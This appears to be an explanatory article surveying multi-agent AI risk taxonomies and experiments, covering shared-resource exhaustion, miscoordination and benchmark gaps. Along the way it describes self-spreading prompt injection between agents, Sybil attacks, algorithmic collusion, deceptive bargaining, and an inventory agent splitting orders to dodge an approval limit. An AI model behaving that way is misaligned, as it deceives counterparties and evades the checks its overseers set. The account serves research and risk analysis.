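# Harms that arise only when AI agents interact, and why single-agent harm taxonomies omit them

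## What harm taxonomies are and what makes a risk multi-agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools such as a web browser or a database. One agent can do damage alone, but some kinds of damage need at least two. For example, ten agents might share a pool of 100 units of computing credit under a rule that lets each take 15. Every agent obeys the rule, and together they ask for 150 units. If they arrive one after another, the first six get 15 each, the seventh gets the last 10, and the other three get nothing.

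An inspector who looked at the agents one at a time would find no fault, since none has exceeded its limit. With six agents, the same rule would do no harm (six times 15 is 90). The harm depends on how many agents there are and what they share, and a description of one agent contains neither fact.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research body Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes a workplace version. An organisation gives a team of agents a fixed daily allowance of calls to an online service. Each agent uses the service whenever that helps its own task. The allowance runs out well before the daily reset and every task stalls, including those of agents that made few calls.

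That example is hypothetical, but an experiment with current models comes close to it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of one language model in charge of four simulated electricity users, who generate a surplus by day and need power at night. All four could draw on a shared energy reserve that refills itself, fastest when it is neither full nor nearly empty. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running but did not tell it to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others took. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, and in the main series of conditions they varied only how fast the reserve refilled. All three models kept the reserve healthy when total demand was at or below the fastest possible refill rate, and overdrew it when demand exceeded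 that rate by 10 or 20 per cent. In the 20 per cent condition, the average reserve fell below its fastest-refilling level between rounds 5 and 7, and the agents' own later service suffered. A separate calculation showed that a sustainable pattern of use existed under the same rules. The simulation is stylised and gave the agents no way to coordinate, so it shows that the problem can occur with 2026 models but not how often it would occur in practice.

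### Agents, principals and systems

Most agents now in use contain a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Reid and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that run in a loop, in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model observes the result and plans again. By their definition, a program that answers once and stops is not an agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, acknowledges that nobody has a clear line between an "agent" and an "AI system". It uses "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems.

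An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. When a traveller's agent books a flight through an airline's agent, the traveller is the principal of the first agent and the airline is the principal of the second.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they have the same principal. Reid and colleagues call any channel for such an effect a link. A link may be a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a folder that both agents read and write. In the case of the 100 units, the pool is the link, and the agents need not exchange messages. Copies of one design count as separate agents, so a company that starts ten instances, each with its own task and its own record of what has happened so far, has ten agents. If those instances run on isolated machines and share nothing, they do not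 form a multi-agent system.

A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure more likely, and a failure mode is a way the system goes wrong. In the pool case, the risk factors are that the limits add up to more than the pool holds and that no agent sees what the others take. Both could persist for months without a failure if few agents happened to draw from the pool on the same day. The failure mode is that the pool runs out, and the harm is whatever follows for the people whose tasks stall.

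### From an incident to a score

A harm taxonomy is a list of harm categories that people use to decide what a safety test should contain. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses ten categories, including direct misuse, unsafe use of tools, privacy and multi-agent risks, to analyze what 40 existing benchmarks cover. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule.

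A benchmark starts with a record of what has gone wrong, or with experts' judgement about what could. Somebody sorts this material into categories, test writers turn each category into cases, and software runs an agent through the cases and adds up the results. Developers often use a shorter version of this process. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and to look for them in the bug tracker and the support queue.

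The test harness, the software at the end of the route, supplies the agent's tools, records its actions and sends the record to a grader, which determines whether the agent passed. Anthropic calls it the "evaluation harness" to distinguish it from the "agent harness" that runs the agent's loop. A grader can examine the transcript, meaning everything the agent wrote and did, or the outcome, meaning the state of the environment afterwards. These can conflict, for example when the agent confirms a flight booking but the database holds no reservation.

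Suppose the taxonomy used to test the agents sharing the pool of 100 units has a category for agents that exceed their permissions. A test writer gives one agent a limit of 15 and a tool for drawing units, and the grader checks that the agent draws no more than 15. All ten agents pass every trial when tested this way, yet together they will exhaust the pool whenever they all take their full allowance. The test was written and run correctly, but the taxonomy had no entry for requests that are each permissible and jointly excessive. As a result, nobody wrote a case with a second agent, the harness never started one, and the grader never checked the pool after ten withdrawals.

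A benchmark score cannot show that a category of harm is missing, because it averages only the cases the benchmark includes. An agent that passes all 200 cases of a ten-category benchmark scores 100 per cent. If the benchmark had an eleventh category, with 20 cases that the agent always fails, the score would be 91 per cent.

A tester who explores a system without a script may find a harm that no list contains, and a test case for one category sometimes exposes another, but nobody can plan on either. Listing a harm doesn't guarantee that testing will find it, since someone still has to build a test that can produce it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how much work that takes. They list 15 risks, including "competitive resource overreach", which is close to the pool case, and build a simulation for each. Every simulation specifies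 a task, the rules of the environment and what counts as failure, and uses an indicator outside the agents to determine whether the failure has occurred. To isolate the effect of interaction, the researchers hold the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed and change only things like who can send messages to whom. In one simulation, several agents compete for cheap computing time and can pay a fee to secure their place in the queue. The team varies the fee and measures how often a few agents capture the cheap tier and leave the rest with slower service or unfinished jobs.

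A harness built for one agent cannot run any of this. Many tests of customer-service agents do include a second model, but it plays a human customer. The grader checks whether the agent under test served that customer properly, not what the two did to anything they share.

### The inclusion test

Hammond and colleagues exclude a risk from the multi-agent category if it "could arise in essentially the same way" with a single AI system. The category covers risks that appear only among several agents, and risks that become much harder to deal with, or different in kind, once there are several. The rule excludes alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, even though many researchers consider it the central problem of AI safety. Multi-agent risks need a separate list because some would remain even if alignment were solved. Agents that each serve their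 principals faithfully can still end up in conflict when the principals want different things.

An agent might delete a file it should have kept. Li and colleagues classify this as unsafe tool use, a destructive side effect of a legitimate task. The file would be lost even if no other agents were present, so this is not a multi-agent risk.

Indirect prompt injection is also not a multi-agent risk, because it requires only one agent. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, such as an order to send the user's passwords to some address, and an agent that visits the page for an innocent reason treats the instruction as a command.

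A hidden instruction becomes a multi-agent risk when the agent that reads it passes it on. Suppose the hidden text also includes an instruction to copy it into every message the agent sends. Each agent that receives such a message and obeys it becomes a new source, so the instruction reaches agents that never visited the page, possibly at other companies. Reid and colleagues call this cascading infection and compare it to a computer virus. A single agent can pick up the instruction, but it takes a group of agents to spread it and turn a local nuisance into a large incident.

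Taxonomies differ in which risks they count as multi-agent. Li and colleagues have a category for multi-agent risks, but they classify injection from one agent to another as prompt injection, along with injection from web pages. That is reasonable if the prompt injection category is meant to group attacks by how they enter a system. But a benchmark can then cover the category using only web pages, without testing whether an injection spreads between agents.

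Two agents that undo each other's work count as a multi-agent risk, even with no attacker involved. For example, an agent assigned to cut costs might shut down idle servers while another, assigned to keep services available, restarts any server that stops. Each does what its principal asked, and each agent's log shows only successfully completed tasks, but the servers stop and restart all night at the company's expense. A single agent given both instructions might also keep reversing itself, but its log would contain both instructions and every reversal, so the agent or anyone reading the log could spot the contradiction. With two agents, the contradiction appears only when the logs are compared. That difference seems large enough to make the risk multi-agent, though the word "essentially" in the rule leaves room for argument.

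The energy experiment is harder to classify than any of these. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, which put too little weight on their own later supply. An agent in sole charge of a reserve could be short-sighted too. If it drained the reserve just as fast, the groups' failure would be one of individual planning, and Hammond and colleagues' rule would exclude it. Every run had four agents, so the results do not show whether the cause was interaction or individual planning. A run in which one agent serves the whole demand would separate the two explanations. For any experiment presented as evidence of a multi-agent risk, it is worth testing whether the harm remains when the other agents are removed and everything else is kept the same.

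Under this rule, a multi-agent risk can also start in a single agent. Reid and colleagues note that many of the failures they examine are single-agent failures that spread or grow. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". This is true, but it covers only the cases where each agent is safe on its own. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) offers a formal proof for those cases. In the others, some of the agents were already unsafe, and interaction within the group made the problem worse.

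### One principal, common rules or neither

Who runs the agents determines who can repair the shared pool. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

If one organisation runs all ten agents, the problem is easy to fix. The organisation can multiply ten by 15, see that the total is too high and cut each limit to 10. It can also inspect every agent, change its instructions or switch it off. Gradient Institute's 2025 report covers only this single-organisation setting, according to the institute's announcement, *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*.

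Suppose instead that ten companies each run one agent on a shared platform. No company can lower another's limit, and a company that tells its own agent to hold back leaves more for the others. Reid and colleagues expect the others to take it, so they conclude that voluntary restraint will not work. The agreement that all ten have signed has to set a rule, such as a quota, and the platform's software has to enforce it.

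In an open environment, such as the public internet, agents meet counterparties that nobody has vetted, and there is no central authority. Even the rule of 15 units per agent doesn't work there, because it assumes that someone can count the agents. An agent that registers under four names can take 60 units. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) describes this trick, known as a Sybil attack, in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. An organisation can respond by restricting what its own agent may do or by dealing only with agents that meet a voluntary standard, but the identity registers and reputation systems that such a standard needs are not yet widely available.

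The number of principals does not determine whether agents share a goal. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on one road, whose owners are different but both care far more about avoiding a crash than about getting slightly ahead. Conversely, the agents that used up the daily allowance of calls all worked for one organisation and still competed for its credit.

An organisation can also leave the single-principal setting without noticing. A company might build a customer-service agent on the assumption that people will write to it. If a customer sends her own agent instead, the company's agent becomes part of a system that the company only partly controls. Reid and colleagues, who spoke with a selection of firms in mid-2026, report that this has begun to happen. Deliberate multi-agent systems were still rare among those firms, and the main exception was coding tools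 that start several worker agents at once. Elsewhere, agents mostly interacted by accident, through the documents, calendars and code that their principals share.

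## How the 2025 reports classify multi-agent risks

Three reports published in 2025 give very different lists of multi-agent risks, and a report from August 2026 revises and extends one of them. Hammond and colleagues identify three ways a group can fail, based on what the agents want, while Gradient Institute identifies six, based on how language models go wrong at work. If ten agents use up a pool of 100 computing credits, a tester could record miscoordination, conflict, mixed-motive dynamics or "shared resource management failure", depending on the list and on who owns the agents.

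### What people want from the agents, and what the agents want

Hammond and colleagues derive their failure modes from two questions. The first is whether people want the agents to cooperate, like members of a team, or to compete, like sellers in a market. The second is whether the agents' goals are identical, different but overlapping, or completely opposed. Combining the two answers to the first question with the three answers to the second gives a grid of six cells.

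When agents fail to cooperate as people want, the failure is called miscoordination if the agents' goals are identical and conflict if their goals only partly overlap. When agents cooperate even though people want them to compete, the failure is called collusion.

Here, two agents have identical goals only if they rank every outcome in the same order, as when a team wins or loses together. If both want a prize only one can win, their goals are opposed, even if their instructions match word for word. Two people rarely have identical goals, since even teammates may care who scores the winning point, but a company can easily give ten agents exactly the same goal.

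"Conflict" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. It covers any outcome, among agents with partly different goals, that could have been better for some of them and worse for none, which economists describe as lying off the Pareto frontier. Suppose two agents bargain over 100 units, and every round without a deal destroys 10 of them. If they agree on an equal split after three such rounds, each gets 35. The same split at the start would have given each 50, so the delayed deal counts as conflict even if neither agent was hostile.

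The grid leaves out the cell in which people want cooperation but the agents' goals are completely opposed. If the two bargainers lose nothing by delaying, they are simply dividing 100 units, which game theorists call a constant-sum game. One agent can gain a unit only if the other loses one, so there is no cooperation to fail. The omission probably matters little, because Hammond and colleagues believe that goals are neither identical nor completely opposed in the vast majority of real strategic interactions. But two agents fighting over a fixed prize can still hurt bystanders, and the grid doesn't cover that harm.

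The pool of 100 credits can fall into any of the three cells on the cooperation side:

- One company owns all ten agents and gives them the shared goal of finishing all ten tasks. Three agents end up without credit, which is miscoordination.
- Ten companies own one agent each. Every agent needs 10 units but draws 15 because the rule allows it. This is conflict, because the first six agents hold 30 units they do not need, and the last three could finish their work with them.
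- Ten companies own one agent each, and each has a use for every unit it can get. The agents are dividing a fixed sum, so the outcome falls in the excluded cell.

The log of withdrawals would be the same in all three cases, so a tester needs to know the agents' goals as well as their actions to use the grid.

Sorting risks by the agents' goals allows a prediction that a list of technical faults would not. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But they warn that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome people want.

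### Seven risk factors

The grid identifies the kind of failure but not its cause. For causes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which can lead to miscoordination, deception and conflict.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, can transform the behaviour of the whole group.
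- Selection pressures: training, and people's choices about which agents to deploy and use, can favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can set off dangerous feedback loops and become unpredictable.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises or build a reputation miss deals that would benefit both sides.
- Emergent agency: a combination of harmless systems can develop goals or abilities that none of them has alone.
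- Multi-agent security: a system with several agents has weak points, and allows attacks, that a single agent does not.

A factor differs from a failure mode because the same factor can lead to different failures. For example, private information can cause miscoordination between agents that share a goal. Two delivery agents at one company might both send a van to the same address because neither knows the other's schedule. When agents have different goals, private information can instead lead to conflict. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent might abandon a deal that both principals wanted because each concealed the price it would accept.

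The report does not always keep failure modes and risk factors separate. A table lists the failure modes and risk factors in each of the 13 case studies, and five cases involve risk factors but no failure mode. One is the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief collapse of US share prices, which the report places under network effects and destabilising dynamics. According to the report, such cases exist because its grid of failure modes covers agents that competently pursue their goals, while many risks come from agents that are incompetent or vulnerable. It discusses those risks under the factors, which therefore serve as both a list of causes and a second list of harms. A test writer whose checklist contained only the three failure modes would have no entry for any of the five cases.

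Hammond and colleagues also state that the factors are "not necessarily exhaustive or mutually exclusive". In their case studies, for example, they classify a hostile instruction that spreads through a network of agents under both network effects and multi-agent security.

The report has 44 authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes, who do not necessarily agree with every claim. They drew on game theory, security research and the study of complex systems, and took their case studies from real events, earlier research and new experiments. Every category has at least one example among the case studies, but these were not sampled in a way that could show how common each category is. Other experts have organised the subject differently. In 2019, for instance, David Manheim listed multi-agent failures as products of over-optimisation, in which a system pursues a measure so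 hard that it departs from what its designers intended. Hammond and colleagues find this approach useful for some of their factors but not all.

### Six failures inside one organisation

Gradient Institute's 2025 report covers agents within a single organisation, assumes that they belong to a trusted network, and excludes adversarial settings. It gives little space to deliberate deception, on the grounds that most organisational risks at the time came from agents that were not capable enough. The report describes six failure modes, each with an invented workplace example.

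A cascading reliability failure starts with one agent's mistake, which other agents accept and build on. For example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and the purchasing, production and transport agents all prepare for the larger number.

In a communication failure, the sender and receiver interpret a message differently. For example, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is fragile but no longer failing. The agent that writes public announcements then tells residents that power is back and they can use it normally.

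An agent with a deficient theory of mind misjudges what other agents know, want or will do. For example, two agents receive the same forecast of a surge in demand. One orders stock to meet it, while the other raises prices so sharply that the surge never comes. Neither considered how the other would respond to the forecast.

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias both lead a group of agents to agree on a wrong answer. In monoculture collapse, the agents run on the same or similar models and share the same blind spots, so they can all fail on the same input without communicating. Conformity bias requires communication, because agents adopt and reinforce one another's errors until the group is confident of something that no member was sure of at first. Hiding the agents' answers from one another should therefore reduce conformity bias but not monoculture collapse.

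Mixed-motive dynamics arise when agents with separate assignments pursue them in ways that harm the organisation. For example, an inventory agent is assigned to keep shelves full, and a finance agent is assigned to reduce the money tied up in stock. When the finance agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. This category resembles what Hammond and colleagues call conflict, and the institute cites their report when describing it.

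The institute observes that many of its six failure modes involve agents "failing incompetently", while mixed-motive dynamics include agents that fail competently. Hammond and colleagues based their grid on competent failure, which explains much of the difference between the two lists, published five months apart.

The institute also estimates where each failure is most likely among four arrangements: an agent working alone, an orchestrator that hands out subtasks to specialists, a swarm working on a shared problem, and a task force whose members have separate standing assignments. Conformity bias and deficient theory of mind are greater concerns in swarms and task forces than under an orchestrator. Mixed-motive dynamics are the greatest concern in task forces.

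Cascading failure is the only one of the six multi-agent failure modes that the institute also assigns to an agent working alone, since a lone agent can misread a number and build a whole plan on it. Under Hammond and colleagues' inclusion rule, a cascade would count as a multi-agent risk only if passing the number between agents makes the error harder to catch or its consequences worse. The institute argues that it does, because the receiving agent usually accepts the number without the sanity check a human colleague might make.

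The institute drew on published research and presents the six as a partial list. It does not rate their severity, which depends on what an organisation uses its agents for.

### Failures across organisational boundaries

The 2025 report and its 2026 successor share four authors. In the successor, Reid and colleagues rearranged the six failure modes. Monoculture, conformity bias and mixed motives are now risk factors, and the first two lead to a single failure mode called false consensus. Theory of mind no longer has its own entry and instead helps to explain why communication fails. The successor also adds failures for agents within one organisation. In shared-understanding drift, agents gradually come to treat something false as an established fact. In context leakage, data that an agent handles for one person turns up in its work for another.

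Some of these failures become harder to prevent when agents from different organisations interact. Two companies may use the same electronic form but mean different things by the field marked "deadline". An error or a malicious instruction can pass from one company's agents to another's, and neither company can see the whole route.

Reid and colleagues add two groups of failures at this boundary. One group, which they call strategic and incentive failures, occurs because the agents' principals have different interests. It includes algorithmic collusion, exhaustion of shared resources and deceptive bargaining, in which an agent might build trust over many small deals and then cheat on a large one.

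The other group, infrastructure and environment failures, involves the systems that the agents share or act on. For example, an outside party might persuade an agent to continue a conversation on a channel that the agreed rules do not cover. Or thousands of shopping agents might switch to the same seller after a small price cut. The seller raises its price in response to the demand, and the agents all leave for the next cheapest seller, where the cycle repeats.

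The pool of 100 credits is a case of shared resource failure, which Reid and colleagues place among the failures between organisations. Their own example, an exhausted daily allowance of calls to an online service, involves a team of agents inside one organisation. It still fits the category because they allow "organisation" to mean any unit with its own authority, including a division or a team, so two departments of the same company can have a cross-organisational failure.

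Open environments such as the public internet add further risks. A population of agents might acquire collective abilities that no member has, or a few agents might gain control of the registries and reputation scores that the others rely on. There is less evidence for these risks than for the others on the list. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents capturing or writing their own infrastructure at scale, and they describe the idea as theoretically grounded.

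They also list failures in how people govern agents, under four headings:

- Attribution: nobody can establish which agent caused an outcome, or who is answerable for it.
- Authorisation: an agent acts without a valid mandate from its principal.
- Oversight: the people in charge cannot keep up with the agents or understand what they are doing.
- Evaluation: tests of individual agents miss what the group does.

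Organisational boundaries make all of these worse. For example, each company's records cover only its own systems, so an investigator may be unable to follow a chain of actions from one company to the next.

Reid and colleagues chose their entries from the research literature, giving more weight to those with better evidence. They also consulted people in industry about current practice. They used AI tools to help search and summarise the literature, and report that they verified the final claims and citations themselves.

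### Risks to society as a whole

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS looked for interactions between AI agents that could harm a large part of society. The harm can be sudden, like a widespread blackout, or slow, like the growth of political polarisation through social media. By this standard, one company running out of computing credits is not a systemic risk, but the failure of a city's electricity supply could be.

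Their study covers emergent risks, which arise from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be deduced from the parts alone. It classifies emergent behaviour using Jochen Fromm's typology, which is based on feedback. In Type I, the parts produce an overall result that does not influence them in turn. For example, when ten agents each draw once from a pool, the total cannot affect the decisions they have already made. In Type II, the overall result feeds back to the parts, as when traders move a price and then react to it. Type III has several feedback loops, some of which may amplify a change while others dampen it. These types do not depend on whether the agents share a goal, so one type can include risks from different categories in Hammond and colleagues' grid.

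Darius and colleagues surveyed existing literature and then constructed two scenarios. In the first, a smart electricity grid, they identify four patterns: trading agents follow one another and make the market volatile, agents collude without an explicit agreement, different kinds of AI agents produce chaotic market behaviour, and agents develop their own ways of communicating. In the second, which concerns social welfare, they identify one pattern, implicit social scoring, in which people in effect receive scores although nobody set up a scoring system.

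A scenario can show how a harm might happen, but not how likely it is. The paper also argues that risks depend on their domain. It notes that a pandemic and a new computer virus may spread through similar structures, but that these could be the only two domains with that structure. If risks do depend on their domain, two scenarios are a narrow basis for a general list.

### How the lists line up

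The table compares the main entries. "Factor" marks an entry that its authors treat as a condition rather than a failure, and a dash means there is no separate entry. The last column contains only the five patterns from the two scenarios.

| What happens | Hammond and colleagues | Gradient Institute (2025) | Reid and colleagues | Darius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with the same goal fail to work together | Miscoordination | Communication failures; deficient theory of mind | Communication failures | – |
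| Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that is better for some and worse for none | Conflict | Mixed-motive dynamics | Deceptive bargaining; shared resource management failure | – |
| Agents cooperate where they should compete | Collusion | – | Algorithmic collusion | Tacit collusion |
| An error spreads from agent to agent | Network effects (factor) | Cascading reliability failures | Cascading reliability failures; shared-understanding drift | – |
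| Agents agree on the same wrong answer | Network effects (factor) | Monoculture collapse; conformity bias | False consensus | – |
| Agents' reactions amplify one another | Destabilising dynamics (factor) | – | Destabilising dynamics | Herding and volatility; chaotic markets |
| A group develops abilities, goals or norms of its own | Emergent agency (factor) | – | Emergent collective agency | Emergent communication; implicit social scoring |
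| Attackers exploit the links between agents | Multi-agent security (factor) | – | Cascading infection; Sybil attacks | – |
| People lose the ability to govern the group | – | – | Attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation failures | – |

Information asymmetries, selection pressures, and commitment and trust have no rows because each can contribute to several of these outcomes.

The lists agree most clearly on collusion, which has its own entry in three of the four, and on errors that spread or that agents share. But this agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be, because later reports partly drew their categories from earlier ones. Gradient Institute cites Hammond and colleagues on mixed motives, and Reid and colleagues revised the institute's earlier list. Darius and colleagues call Hammond and colleagues' report the closest to their own, and say they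 generalised many of its risks and added others, such as risks from an agent's exit.

Scope explains most of the gaps in the 2025 Gradient column. The report is about one organisation's trusted agents, so attackers and competing companies are largely outside its scope, and it mentions collusion only as a possible result of mixed motives. When largely the same authors widened the scope in 2026, they added entries for collusion, attacks and destabilising dynamics. The entry for implicit social scoring likewise reflects Darius and colleagues' interest in slow harm to society.

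The reports' different treatment of governance failures is harder to attribute to scope, because people need to trace actions and supervise groups of agents in every setting. Hammond and colleagues discuss diffuse accountability, but as an implication of multi-agent risks rather than a failure mode.

Scope doesn't explain why monoculture is classified differently either. For agents within a single organisation, the same institute called it a failure mode in 2025 and a risk factor in 2026. The label affects how someone would test for it. Treating monoculture as a risk factor gives a tester reason to run the same task with identical models and with a mixture, then compare how often each group agrees on a wrong answer. A tester who treats it as a failure mode might check only whether identical agents fail together, and never learn whether a mixture would have done better.

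The number of categories a benchmark covers is a poor guide to which harms it can detect, because the lists divide the subject so differently. A benchmark could test for each of Gradient Institute's six failure modes without testing for price-fixing between companies, and one that covered all three of Hammond and colleagues' failure modes could have no test in which a misread number passes from agent to agent.

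## Miscoordination between agents that share a goal

In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff, which depends on the combination of actions they choose. No player gains from another's loss, so none has a reason to deceive or obstruct the others. (Agents that fight because their principals gave them incompatible instructions have different goals, so their fights count as conflict.) The players can still do badly, because such a game often has several equally good solutions that work only if everyone follows the same one. Hammond and colleagues point out that driving on the left and driving on the right both keep people safe, but only if everyone chooses the same side.

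Competent agents that share a goal can still choose incompatible solutions. Suppose a hospital's booking agents send one another dates in the form 04/05. Some put the day first and mean 4 May, while others put the month first and mean 5 April. The payoff is 1 if the writer and the reader use the same convention and 0 if they do not. Any competent agent that knew its partner's convention would adopt it. An agent that does not know it has no reason to prefer either format, however long it studies the game, because the two are equally good.

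An agent paired with a copy of itself always scores 100 per cent, because both use the same date format. Suppose instead that agents are paired at random, and that a share *s* of the hospital's agents put the day first while the rest put the month first. The chance that the writer puts the day first and the reader puts the month first is *s*(1 − *s*), and the reverse mismatch is equally likely, so a pair fails with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). At *s* = 0.5, half of all pairs fail. At *s* = 0.9, only 18 per cent fail, but agents in the minority fail 90 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those in the majority. With ten equally common formats, 90 per cent of pairs would fail, even though every agent would still score 100 per cent against its copy.

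Designers of game-playing programs can often ignore this problem because many games have two players with completely opposed interests. Each player in such a game has a strategy that guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong player without knowing which opponent it will face. An agent that writes dates day-first, however, can't be sure they will be understood unless it knows who will read them.

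### Opposite conventions

Hammond and colleagues tested the driving case with language models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on US rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described simulated scenes of an ambulance approaching from behind on a two-lane road, and each driver model chose a move. A run failed if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. Pairs of ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 runs, and the fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40.

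The experiment is dated, since far more capable models have replaced GPT-3.5. It also had no sensors or continuous steering, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents opposite conventions. It shows how much damage such conventions can do, but not how often agents would hold them without being set up to.

Newer models arrive at opposite conventions without special training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that must work together at their first meeting, with no chance to agree on anything beforehand. In one game, Cat & Dog, a player called Alice sees an animal that her partner Bob, behind a wall, cannot see. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the wall, which loses 5 points, or end the game, which gains 1 point.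 Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stops and gains half a point. The two share every gain and loss.

Removing the wall yields 5 points for certain, because Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly. Using the light yields 10 points if Bob reads it as Alice meant it and −10 if he guesses the other animal. If *p* is the probability that he reads it as she meant it, the light yields 20*p* − 10 points on average, which is more than 5 only when *p* is above 75 per cent. If Bob is a stranger, Alice has no basis for putting *p* above 50 per cent, at which the light yields zero points on average, so she should remove the wall.

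The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, to write programs that could play either role and would score well with an independently written program in the other. The average score was 9.75 when one program played both roles and −0.51 when programs from two different models played together. Of the games between different models' programs, 51 per cent ended with zero points or fewer, close to the 50 per cent that the formula gives for an evenly divided population.

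The models' written reasoning shows how the division arises. Many models put things in alphabetical or numerical order, but not the same things. One program ranks cat before dog and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb means cat, while another treats off and on as 0 and 1, so a lit bulb means dog. When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 played move by move instead of writing programs, Gemini noted that neither meaning was inherently better, then chose "on means cat" as the usual one. GPT-5.2 called "on means dog" the natural convention.

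Shared language can also solve the problem. In another game, played with cards, there are two equally good conventions. Programs from different models mostly picked the same alphabetical one and averaged 9.53 points out of 10. Older training methods, which ignore the wording, produce a safe strategy that scores 8. In the hospital example, a cue that every agent interprets alike moves *s* towards 0 or 1, where mismatches are rare. Cat & Dog also has cues, but the models disagree on which to follow.

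### When copies fail to coordinate

Unlike the agents in the date example, language models do not always follow the same convention. When Hayler and colleagues had Grok 4.1 Fast play Cat & Dog with another instance of itself, the pair failed in 53 per cent of games. Pairs of programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on separate occasions failed in 83 per cent of games, although that figure comes from only three pairs.

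Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself did not help. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 per cent of trials without this information, but in only about 5 per cent with it. It relied on the light almost every time, as if a copy were sure to interpret the signal the same way, but GPT-5.2 did not interpret the signal consistently.

Some tasks fail because the agents behave identically. Hayler and colleagues cite a 2024 video of two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go first. Giving way works well with human drivers, who then go ahead, but two cars that both give way block each other. One has to go first, and nothing about either car determines which. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a shared programming project, where 30 agents running on the same model started work at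 the same moment and 18 of them each created a separate line of development with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Testing an agent against a copy of itself can therefore hide failures that appear with other partners, as with the hospital's dates, or produce failures that a less similar partner might avoid, as in the narrow passage.

### Credit, experience, messages and beliefs

Agents can usually improve by noticing which of their actions worked, but this is harder when several agents act at the same time. Suppose two agents run an online shop. One improves the product pages, which adds 4 sales a day, while the other changes the checkout, which loses 6. Both agents see sales fall by 2 a day. If each blames its own change and reverses it, the shop loses the improvement, and if each blames the other's change, the harmful one stays. Hammond and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem,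 and it gets worse as more agents learn at once.

Experience with a particular partner is often the easiest way to fix a mismatch. Hayler and colleagues also ran a ten-round version of Cat & Dog with different labels. If the first signal is misread, the players lose 10 points but learn to switch to the other meaning, and nine correct rounds bring their total to 80. Removing the wall every time would safely earn 50. Two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8, and two of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. The programs did much worse, and those from different models averaged only 25.5 together, well below the safe total. In many real encounters, an agent deals with its counterpart only once and has no chance to adjust.

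Messages help only if the sender and the receiver understand them in the same way. The Gradient Institute example of a power substation reported as "stable" shows how this can fail in ordinary English. Hayler and colleagues found a comparable failure in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Experienced players often treat a hint about a card as a signal to play it. In many of the failed games, the agent receiving the hint assumed this rule but the agent giving it did not.

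Agents also fail when they misjudge what others know. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option. The facts that favoured the better option were divided among them, so each agent knew something the others didn't. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Across 400 trials per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running the other Claude models chose it 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

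Most of these groups did worse than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, even though the agents could speak freely and wanted the same result. To succeed, an agent had to realise that its private fact might change the decision, and the others had to take that agent seriously when it contradicted an apparent consensus. Anthropic notes that human groups fail at this task in the same way, with people leaving the private fact unsaid or dropping it once a majority has formed.

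Trusting a lone partner more would help here but could hurt when a partner lies. In a companion test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. At higher rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. An agent therefore has to judge when to believe a partner, because a general instruction to be more trusting or more sceptical would improve results on one test and worsen them on the other.

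### Agents that work on the same software

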